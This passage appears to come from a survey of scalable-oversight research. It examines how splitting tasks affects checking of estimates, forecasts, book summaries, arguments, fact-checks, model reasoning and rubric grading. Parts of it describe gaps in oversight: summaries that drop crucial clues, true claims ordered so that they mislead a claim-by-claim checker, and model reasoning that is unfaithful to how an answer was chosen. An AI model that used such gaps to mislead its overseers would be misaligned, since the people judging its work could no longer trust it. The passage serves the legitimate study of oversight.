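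Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a range of possible values for each quantity, with probabilities. Some judged the quantity directly, some used a split that the researchers supplied, and some devised their own. Neither kind of split significantly improved the middle estimate or made the stated probabilities more realistic. Direct guesses tended to be too low and split estimates too high, as with the accidents and the immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong report that the participants had been given the population of the United States. They also report that the participants had rated the parts as easier than the whole, so parts that feel easier are evidently not always judged more accurately.

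Splitting also did not help with a quantity that people had some experience of. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students predicted how long they would need for a project, both as a whole and task by task. They gave ranges with only a 1% chance that the actual time would fall below and a 1% chance that it would fall above, but almost half of the actual times fell outside them. Dividing the project into tasks did not widen the ranges. Experience makes a direct guess harder to improve on, and some of that experience may be expertise that cannot be put into steps.

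An overseer usually has an answer to check. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) studied something closer to this in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*. They trained people to evaluate somebody else's estimate by splitting the question into parts themselves. People learned to do this well, but a wrong belief about a single fact could seriously bias the check. A judge who is badly mistaken about one such fact may reject a correct answer or accept one that shares the mistake.

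### Language models and Fermi problems

Language models also pull their estimates towards the middle. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put 529 Fermi questions to 15 open models, hundreds of times each. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around two million. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case, because about 90% of the variation in error was common to all of the model's answers to the same question. Voting could correct errors in the million-move puzzle because most wrong moves there varied from sample to sample, but most of the error in these estimates does not.

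Splitting the estimate into factors made the models less accurate in one test, although it had helped people with large numbers. The models listed the factors and a program multiplied them, which ruled out arithmetic errors. The average error was already more than a hundredfold, and this procedure increased it by another factor of about 3.5. The share of answers that were off by more than a hundredfold rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute this to the models choosing the wrong factors. A product of several wrong factors can be off by almost any amount, while a single wrong guess tends to stay within a plausible range. Giving the models a list of reference values made the estimates even worse.

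In a milder version, each model followed one of five templates for breaking the problem down. This reduced the error by 4.6%, but the reduction could be chance, given how many methods were tested. The ordinary prompt also asked for explicit reasoning, so neither test compares breaking the problem down with a pure guess. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off. Stronger models may well choose better factors.

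### Sub-questions in forecasting

A forecast is also an estimate of an unknown number, the probability of an event. Researchers usually score forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* shows mathematically that here too, splitting can reduce or increase random error, depending on how reliably people judge the components. But most forecasting questions do not come with a formula for combining the parts.

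Telling a model to split the question has done little on its own. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models from 2024. Compared with simply asking for a probability, a prompt for a Fermi estimate worsened the Brier score by 0.008, one for breaking up the event worsened it by 0.007, and one for breaking up the time period improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was significant. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and adjusts it for each piece of evidence, made the score significantly worse, by 0.030. It also moved the forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt, apparently without good reason.

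Researching the sub-questions separately looks more promising. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 questions about subjects such as regulation, markets, diplomacy and court cases. A model wrote three to five sub-questions for each, GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of repeated resamplings of the questions, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

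It is also unclear how much of this gain came from splitting. The sub-questions brought in additional research, which GPT-5 did two days after the research on the main questions, when there was more news to find. The improvement was entirely in calibration, which measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at telling events that would happen from those that would not.

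The model chose the sub-questions itself, and models may not be good at choosing them. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed their conclusion. They asked models to name the cruxes of 59 college basketball games and 15 other events in advance, then compared many finished forecasts to find the actual ones. The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than they would have if the labels had been shuffled at random. For one game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

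This shows that models predict their own disagreements badly, but a sub-question can be informative even if every forecast answers it the same way. Reber and colleagues mention a more direct test, CruxBench, which scores a sub-question, or crux, by how far its resolution moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time of resolution at random. Models have so far shown only a slight ability to find sub-questions that move a market.

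Related questions can also serve as checks on a forecast, with logic supplying the rule for combining them. The probabilities that a bill will pass and that it will not must add up to 1. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), making a model's forecasts on logically related questions more consistent lowered its Brier score on the original questions from 0.152 to about 0.138. The score improved by about 11% on questions from prediction markets and 8% on questions generated from datasets. Checking consistency can reveal an error without identifying which forecast is wrong, and it cannot reveal errors that are consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives the bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing is consistent even if the bill has no chance of passing.

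## Summarising a book

The right summary of a novel can't be looked up, unlike the number of car accidents a country had in a year. Two good summaries can include different events, and a person has to know the book to judge either of them. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents a project on this task as the first large-scale practical work on extending supervision to output that people struggle to evaluate. The project's managers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, had helped propose amplification and recursive reward modelling three years earlier.

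### From passages to a whole book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the training books, mostly fiction, averaged over 100,000 words, so a simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a page or two). The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised ten to thirteen of these summaries together in at most 192 tokens. It then merged up to eight summaries at a time until one was left, of at most 384 tokens. An average book had about 200 passages and usually three levels of merging, and the final summary was roughly 300 times shorter than the book.

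Nobody had to think of sub-questions, because every question in the tree was how best to summarise a given text. The recombination rule was the model's own skill at merging summaries. With each text, the model received as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, so it had some information about what came before but none about what came later.

OpenAI paid labellers to write summaries for the model to imitate. The labellers then chose the better of two summaries by the model, and the researchers used these choices to train it further with a reward model. The researchers started with the opening passages of books, then added the first merged summary, and finally drew tasks from the whole tree. At every level the labellers compared a summary only with the text directly beneath it, so they judged a merged summary by reading the summaries that the model had merged, not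 the pages of the book.

### Ratings and labour

For the final test, the researchers took 40 of the most popular books of 2020, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two labellers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, received a 6, about the average for a human summary according to OpenAI. Over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

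The labellers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters. *In an Instant* is a novel about a dead girl who watches over her family after a crash. In one summary, the model wrote that the crash killed the girl's best friend, then described the friend attending a wedding. The model also tended to miss the point of a book, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. Non-fiction was generally easier. All six non-fiction books were among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

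Reading a book took a labeller over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took at least another hour. Wu and colleagues estimate that this is more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time needed for 100,000 judgements and written summaries in the tree, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

However, labellers saved this time by judging a sample of tasks and trusting the model's summaries of everything they had not read, not by checking a whole book faster. They needed about two and a half minutes to read one passage, so reading all 200 would take more than eight hours.

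### A clue on page 20

Suppose that on page 20 of a detective novel, while the guests argue about a will, the housekeeper winds a clock with her left hand. On page 300 the detective explains that the killer was left-handed and has the housekeeper arrested, and the author relies on the reader to remember the clock. The summary of page 20 has room for about a hundred words, so it covers the argument and leaves out the clock. It is a good summary of that page, and a labeller would be right to prefer it, since the instructions penalised gratuitous small details.

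Once the summary of page 20 omits the clue, the summaries built on it can't recover it. Suppose that in another edition of the novel the housekeeper uses her right hand, which removes the clue. If the summary of page 20 is the same for both editions, the model receives identical text at every later step and can't tell them apart, however skilled it is. The final summary can still name the killer, because the name appears on page 300, but it can't explain how a reader could have guessed. A labeller who compares the final summary with the summaries beneath it will find nothing missing. The final summary could include the clue only if the detective mentioned the clock again on page 300.

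Every judgement in this example is correct, but the result is incomplete. The split fails the third condition, that a judge can decide each part without seeing the rest, because nobody can tell from page 20 alone whether the clock matters. Wu and colleagues recognise that mystery novels pose this problem. They also describe a harder case, where small signs of love or resentment build up over many chapters. Each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary, but together they may be a main theme of the book.

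A small test by the same researchers suggests how much the model lost by not knowing what would matter. For each of 100 questions about books and film scripts, they included the question in every prompt in the tree so that the model could keep relevant details. The text at the top then clearly answered 29 of the questions correctly, compared with 10 when the model summarised without seeing the question. With this method, the model must process the whole book again for each question. Someone must also ask the right question, and a reader has no reason to ask about left-handed characters before page 300.

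### False statements on the way up

A false statement is easier to trace than a missing clue. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Missing context caused this error too, but a reader who doubts the claim can trace it down the tree to the passage and correct the summary, whereas a reader who suspects that a clue is missing has no sentence to trace.

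Labellers were instructed to judge a merged summary against the summaries below it, which made even false statements hard to catch at higher levels. If a lower summary mentions a marriage proposal where the book has a dance, a merged summary that repeats the proposal counts as accurate, and one that correctly mentions the dance counts as inaccurate. Not every such error reaches the top, because a summary, unlike a formal proof, drops most of what is beneath it, including most of the mistakes. A mistake about a minor scene will probably disappear after a level or two, but one about who died in a crash is likely to survive.

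Wu and colleagues found that labellers rated whole-book summaries significantly lower than the tasks at any single level. They attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. Only labellers who had read the book could see the errors a merged summary had inherited from its direct input, because the others judged the summary against that input.

Poor summaries at the bottom also made supervision harder higher up. Labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. More training on the bottom level improved the summaries one level up, but training on the whole tree did no better than training on only the first group of passages and their merged summary. The last model trained on the whole tree was worse at every level, and the researchers could not find out why. They wanted labellers to consult the book whenever the summaries were confusing,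 but GPT-3's short input limit and the extra complexity ruled that out at the time.

### When the whole book fits

Two years later, the usual method was still to split the book. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarise 100 new books in two ways. One was Wu and colleagues' merging method, without the special training. The other was to go through the book in order, revising a single running summary. Annotators who had not read the books marked whatever confused them, and found 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones, although the running summaries were more detailed. With both methods, more than half of the problems were omissions that left a visible gap, such as a character who was introduced but never explained. The annotators could not have noticed an omission that left no gap, such as the missing clock, and Chang and colleagues did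 not measure whether the summaries were true to the books.

By 2025 some models could take in a whole novel at once. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compares direct and merged summaries that Llama 3.1, an open model with a 128,000-token limit, wrote of 194 recent books. It also tests adding sentences from the book to the summaries at each merge, and merging such sentences alone. The table gives some results for the larger version of the model. The first score, out of 100, measures how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary. The second comes from checking every claim in the summaries of one novel.

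| Method | Match with expert summaries | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct summary | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Merged summaries | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Merged summaries with sentences from the book | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Merged sentences from the book only | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Merging captured more of what the experts considered important, but the comparison put the direct method at a disadvantage because the books averaged 133,000 tokens and the researchers cut off whatever exceeded the model's limit. The two methods scored almost the same on an automatic measure that compared the summaries with the books themselves. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models that can take in more than a whole novel at once. Splitting remains common with smaller models, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) used both methods from *BooookScore* for books that exceed a model's limit.

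Adding sentences from the book gave the best results because the model could check the lower summaries against the original words. The added sentences would probably not preserve the clue, because a program picks them from each passage at the bottom of the tree, again without access to the ending, and later levels can choose only from those. Using sentences alone gave the worst results, since they tended to be casual dialogue or description and left too little room for the main events.

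### A model that chooses what to open

The clue is lost because the model chooses what to keep before it has read the later pages that show what matters. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) avoids this by keeping the whole text available. The text is stored outside the model, which at first receives only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. The model then writes short programs that search the text, cut out pieces and send them to further copies of a model, each with its own question. It looks at some of the results and chooses what to open next. After reading page 300, such a model could search the whole novel for the housekeeper's hands and find page 20, though it might not run that search.

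On a test whose answers were scattered among 1,000 documents, far more than GPT-5 could take in, the recursive method answered 91.3% of the questions, compared with 70.5% for a system that kept summarising what it had read so far. The summaries came from a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference. The method also helped with texts that GPT-5 could easily take in whole but evidently could not fully use. On a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, 58 with one level of further calls, and 76 with three levels.

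The model must then choose how to split the task, and models often do this badly. On a set of long problems made up of dependent steps, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the recursive method, and 65.6% when the prompt also gave hints on how to split them. On the mathematical problems in that set, the recursive method without hints cut its success from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding more levels of recursion can also make results worse. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did worse on a counting task when its helpers could call helpers of their own. Zhang and colleagues trace its trouble with deeper recursion to programming mistakes that recurred in the lower-level calls. None of these tasks involved summarising a novel, so it remains untested whether a model working this way would notice the clock.

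### Judging without reading the book

A model that can read a whole novel can summarise it without the tree that Wu and colleagues used, but a person still needs twelve hours to read the novel before judging the summary. The judge therefore still needs a way to split the work, though not necessarily the same tree. The judge can divide the finished summary into separate claims and look up the passages that bear on each. This is still slow if people do all of it. Ou and Lapata checked the claims for only one novel, and cite an earlier project that needed ten hours of work per book on top of the reading.

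*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can do this checking, using texts of up to 100,000 tokens and summaries that sometimes contain false statements. One method it covers cuts the summary into short segments, matches each with a stretch of the novel, and passes the summary only if every segment passes. Ordinary searches for matching passages tend to return isolated fragments, so this method tries to keep each stretch continuous. But many of the errors show up only when one compares different chapters. For example, a claim about why a character left home may depend on two scenes hundreds of pages apart.

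Checking a summary's claims also doesn't reveal what it omits, and a summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. A model that has read the whole book can help in a way that GPT-3 could not. It can show the judge pages 20 and 300 together and point out that the summary ignores the connection between them, which the judge can confirm in a few minutes. But the judge can't confirm this way that nothing else is missing. A second model could look for omissions, as Leike and colleagues suggested for splits in general, but it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the summary. If both miss the connection, the judge has no reason to open the book at page 20.

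## Checking a text or an argument one claim at a time

Someone who checks a summary of a book claim by claim can usually consult the book when in doubt. In 2020, Ought ran a stricter experiment in which judges saw one step of an argument about a film review at a time, without the review or the other steps. This experiment divided up evaluation, unlike Ought's earlier relay of programmers.

### Arguments about film reviews

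In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews like those of the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using a few subclaims and short quotations that supported them. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked out quotations that undermined the argument.

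Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if every subclaim was true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. An argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument had about four steps, and seven or eight people on average judged each step. Judges who saw a claim without an argument could not tell whether it was true. With the most favourable settings, judging the steps accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. These settings rejected an argument if practically the lowest rating on any step was below 23%, which came close to giving every judge a veto. Such a strict rule worked because most judges were too trusting and usually gave even false claims an average rating above 50%.

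Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, so they probably make the method look better than it is. A milder rule required about three quarters of the ratings on each step to be above 50%. Half the true claims passed under that rule, and so did eight or nine of the false ones. (Ought lists nine, but its accuracy figures imply eight.) A simpler version with quotations and no subclaims did almost as well as the full arguments, so the experiment does not show that the extra level of subclaims helped.

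The judges caught false claims when one step looked implausible on its own. The false claims they missed were mostly ones where the argument lacked a step it needed. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film was political, its reception was politically charged, and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was excited that the *politics* was spreading, and the reviewer actually welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked a gap of this kind in eight of the nine false arguments on Ought's list. The second expert could see the gap but could reply only with quotations from the review, which could not show that the argument was missing a step.

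Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" to insult them as immature adults, one of whom had finished college. Anyone who read the review would have understood this, but the evidence was scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A paragraph can make a film sound good without any one sentence praising it, so an expert who must prove this with short quotations has little to quote.

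Ought suggested letting the second expert object in their own words and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not yet tested either change. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote the arguments, and they chose claims that suited small trees.

### From a biography to a list of facts

Automatic fact-checkers also divide a text into claims, but they look for the evidence themselves. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this method to short biographies written by language models. A model breaks each sentence into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each. A program then searches the person's Wikipedia page for relevant passages, and a model uses them to decide whether each fact is true. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues also had people check biographies this way, at about $4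 each. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each and scored 58%.

One sentence in a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia named three television programmes she had appeared in, and it produced eight facts.

| Atomic fact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various television shows | Supported |
| Garcia has been in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
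| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia has been in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

Annotators marked two facts irrelevant because those facts only added detail to appearances that Wikipedia did not support. Four of the eight facts are supported, so the sentence scores 50%. But Wikipedia confirms only one of the three appearances, so splitting the sentence into just those three would have given it 33%. The scores differ because FActScore counts every fact equally, including the trivial one that *ASAP* is a television show.

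FActScore averages the verdicts, so a few wrong ones barely change the score, and wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel, as they can in a Fermi estimate. The best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human scores. But a checker can get the average nearly right without judging individual facts well. On ChatGPT's biographies, one checker scored 80 out of 100 at picking out unsupported facts but made the biographies look almost seven points more accurate than they were. Another scored 71, but its average was off by 0.4 points. The second checker is more useful for comparing two models, but a supervisor who wants to know which statements are false would do better with the first.

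### Making each claim stand alone

In the original list, several of Garcia's facts began with "she". A judge who receives one of them alone can't tell who "she" is, so someone has to put the name in. FActScore didn't need the name because it searched only the page about the person in question, but a checker that searches the whole web needs it.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives a harder example. A passage about a Russian fighter aircraft ended by naming what the aircraft's success would depend on. FActScore's method turned part of this into the claim that one factor is its performance in combat, which leaves out both the aircraft and what the factor would affect. VeriScore, a variant that keeps only verifiable claims, dropped that part of the passage.

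A claim can lose information about timing as well as names. The sentence about Garcia used "since" to place her appearances after an earlier event, but none of the eight facts includes that word. If she had joined *ASAP* before the event, the sentence would be wrong, but every fact about *ASAP* would still pass.

Restoring the context means rewriting the claim, which may change its meaning. *VetScore* (2026) describes a manual check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions, in which 11 of the splits had problems. Five had slightly changed the meaning, three had left a claim only partly split, and two had left a word such as "it" unexplained. Correcting them made little difference to the scores. A rewrite does more harm if it repairs a mistake, because the judge then approves a claim that the text did not make. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026), on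 checking database queries, therefore requires a split to preserve every error in the original, and warns that a language model may silently change what is being checked. A chatbot silently changed the faulty factorisation that Bastounis and colleagues asked it to translate into Lean.

### Wrong splits, lost context and wrong verdicts

A checker can therefore reach a wrong result because it split the text badly, because a claim lost its context, or because the judge gave the wrong verdict on a clear claim. These errors need different remedies. A better judge does not help if the claims misrepresent the text. If the search finds the wrong evidence, the verdict can be wrong however well the text was split.

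Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from one of their checkers. In 21 cases, the search had not found a passage that settled the matter. In five, other passages had led the model to the wrong verdict, and in two the claim depended on missing context. The model had the right passage and still got the answer wrong in only one case, and the remaining case was an annotator's mistake. Many of the searches failed because the checker needed to establish that something was absent. Confirming that an actor was never in a certain film, for example, may require reading the whole page. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with missing evidence.

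Hu and colleagues tested how much splitting a text matters by running the same checkers on whole and split texts. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. FActScore's method produced more pieces than VeriScore's, and on the longer texts the difference was about nine per answer instead of five.

| Texts and checker | No split | VeriScore split | FActScore split |
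|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Longer answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Longer answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On single claims, the finer split slightly improved AlignScore, which had been little better than guessing, but lowered the score of the much stronger MiniCheck by nine points. On longer answers, only the coarser split helped, and it improved both checkers slightly. Hu and colleagues attribute these results to a trade-off. Each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but each also brings another chance of a bad search or a garbled claim. A strong checker gains less from the easier pieces and is hurt just as much by the extra errors.

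When a model looked for mistakes in the FActScore pieces and revised them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the longer answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result without a split, so bad splits had caused most of the loss in accuracy. These models date from 2024, and the pattern suggests that today's stronger models would gain less accuracy from splitting short texts. Even *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting left GPT-4's accuracy practically unchanged, at two to four times the cost. But a verdict on the whole text doesn't show which statement is wrong, so a supervisor might still want the split.

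### How finely to split

Later work has mostly stopped looking for one correct size of claim. Human annotators and ChatGPT disagreed about it in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), dividing 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, with ChatGPT usually making more. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the best size depends on the checker, and that one small model did better with claims somewhat larger than FActScore's. It proposes training a splitter for each checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) instead sets explicit limits on splitting to avoid breaking claims up too far.

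Claims can also be too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim still contained several statements, the checker tended to accept them all on evidence for only some. Ought's judges did something similar with the film banned in China. They had good evidence that the reviewer was excited, and accepted the rest of the claim on that basis.

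When a claim is split into pieces, each piece needs its own evidence. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved accuracy only when each piece came with evidence chosen for it, and could make results worse when every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim. A system that splits text well but is bad at finding evidence for each piece may therefore do better without splitting.

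People keep splitting despite these drawbacks because the parts can be easier to check than the whole, as with database queries. Suppose a query should add up the revenue from orders that are unusually small for the part in question. Someone who reads the whole query may see only that it looks plausible. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* divides such a query into questions about which parts qualify, what counts as small for each part, which orders fall below that limit, and what their revenue adds up to. A person can check each of these against the original request. But each further split adds a judgement and may separate facts that a judge needs to see together, so here too the best split depends on who is judging.

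### True parts that mislead together

A judge who checks every claim perfectly can still miss a deception that lies in how the claims fit together, even if each claim is perfectly clear. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, whose partner Mike is violent towards her. They break up, and she later goes out with John. Another version of the story contains the same events but puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

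If both versions break down into the same list of facts, a judge will reach the same verdicts for both, and any recombination rule that uses only those verdicts will give both versions the same score. The two editions of the detective novel posed the same problem.

Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent account in the shuffled order. The shuffle reversed the order of 80–90% of event pairs in the easiest cases and 5–15% in the hardest. The score is the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing gives 50%.

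FActScore with GPT-4o mini scored 50.5%. The same model scored 64.2% when it compared the whole account with the source, the best result among the existing methods. The models tested all date from 2024 or 2025, and a current model that reads the whole text might do much better. A newer model would not fix FActScore, because splitting the text into claims discards information the method needs.

Zheng and colleagues' DoveScore method adds the missing information by checking the order of events as well as each fact. A model orders the events once according to the source and once according to the account, and the score drops for every pair of events whose order differs. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the result to 65.3%, well above FActScore but barely above reading the whole text, and it did slightly worse than whole-text reading on the hardest cases. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching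 190 for an account with 20 events, so DoveScore has the model sort the whole list at once to save computation. This requires a large judgement of the kind that splitting was meant to avoid.

Relations other than order matter too, and Hu and colleagues found that splitting a text into claims also drops causes, contrasts and comparisons. Omissions can mislead as well, as they can in book summaries. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England that dwells on her exclusion from the succession and never explains how she regained her place. Its facts are accurate, and FActScore does not penalise the omission. A checker could ask about each relation separately, but someone would first have to know which relations mattered.

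Min and colleagues warned that their method may not suit text that contains deliberate deception. This is a serious limit for supervision, because training a system to score well with a claim-by-claim checker does not discourage it from arranging true claims misleadingly. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies how coordinated sources can deceive an AI agent by showing it selected true posts in a chosen order. It measures separately whether each post is true, whether the posts together support the suggested conclusion, and whether the agent accepts that conclusion. In a debate, an opponent could point out the false implication.

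### What isolation keeps out

Showing a judge only one part of a text hides anything in the rest that might mislead them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a language model's own reasoning. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it chose for some other reason, and a judge who checks the steps of that explanation learns little about the answer.

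The researchers gave a model from the Claude 1.3 family 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the first method, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in the same text. In the third, called factored decomposition, a fresh call to the model answered each sub-question, such as how big a kangaroo's pouch is, without seeing the original question. A final call then used those answers to answer the original question.

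| Measure | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

If a model uses its reasoning, a mistake planted in that reasoning should change its answer. Planted mistakes changed the answer far more often with either kind of sub-question. When the researchers instead cut the reasoning short, the model that used separate calls also needed more of the reasoning to reach its usual answer.

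Answering sub-questions in separate calls was about four percentage points less accurate than step-by-step reasoning, but it still beat the 79.7% that the model achieved from worked examples without writing any reasoning. When the user suggested a wrong answer, separate calls were the most accurate of the three methods and sub-questions in a single text were the least accurate, so the protection came from isolating the sub-questions and not from splitting the question alone. The protection was incomplete because the final call still included the user's suggestion. In another test, where the correct choice in every worked example was A, the three methods hardly differed.

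Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning, so these measures are indirect. The experiment also covers only one model from 2023 and four sets of questions. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and both the benefit and the drawback may be quite different in size for those models.

Isolation also depended on the model writing sub-questions that could be understood on their own. The model sometimes wrote one that made no sense without the original question, then repeated it when a fresh call could not answer it.

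## Grading research against a tree of criteria

A research paper can fail even if every claim in it is true, because the experiments may be badly chosen or the result may already be known. Graders judge such work in parts using a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that good work should meet. These criteria describe qualities of the work rather than individual claims in it. Developers now use rubrics to train AI systems and to test them on work that has no single right answer.

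### Replicating a paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The agents had to write their own code and a script that ran everything, and the researchers ran that script on a fresh machine before grading the output.

Two engineers drafted a tree of criteria for each paper, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. Drafting and correcting each tree took several weeks. The root is the replication of the paper's core contributions, and the criteria become more specific at each level below it. The researchers kept splitting criteria until an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, of which 3,674 concern whether the code is correct, 4,076 whether it ran, and 566 whether the results match those in the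 paper.

Each leaf passes or fails. Every criterion above the leaves, up to the root, gets the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it. The weights reflect how important a criterion is compared with the others under the same parent, not how hard it is to meet. Starace and colleagues designed the trees so that a criterion is met if everything beneath it passes, so a score of 100% means that every criterion has been met.

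Lower scores are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main test, averaged 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on the code criteria, 1.8% on running the code and 0.7% on matching results, so it had written a fair amount of plausible code but replicated almost nothing. On three of the papers, the best attempts by machine-learning researchers with or studying for doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, but only 8.9% on matching results.

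An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers used an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 per attempt. They compared its verdicts with human grading of five partial replications. The judge's F1 score, which is lowered by both wrong passes and wrong fails, was 0.83. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The judge did best on results, at 0.94, and worst on code, at 0.72, where the agents earned nearly all of their marks.

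For each leaf, this judge saw the whole paper, some of the other criteria and the files most relevant to that leaf, whereas the judges in Ought's experiment worked in isolation. Starace and colleagues also tried cutting off the tree below its third level and having the judge score whole branches at once. On one submission, this cost a tenth as much and gave a similar score. They found other cases where it worked badly, but they expect better judges to need less splitting.

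### What a weighted average forgives

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method produces more accurate image classifiers than the old one, and also reports some side experiments. Its tree of criteria gives 40% of the weight to the code, 20% to running the experiments and 40% to the results. An agent submits a replication in which everything works except that the new method is no better than the old one.

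| Leaf | Share of its branch | Share of the total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code for the new method | 1/2 of code | 20% | Pass |
| Correct code for the old method | 1/2 of code | 20% | Pass |
| Main comparison ran | 1/2 of runs | 10% | Pass |
| Side experiments ran | 1/2 of runs | 10% | Pass |
| New method is more accurate | 3/4 of results | 30% | Fail |
| Side experiments match the paper | 1/4 of results | 10% | Pass |

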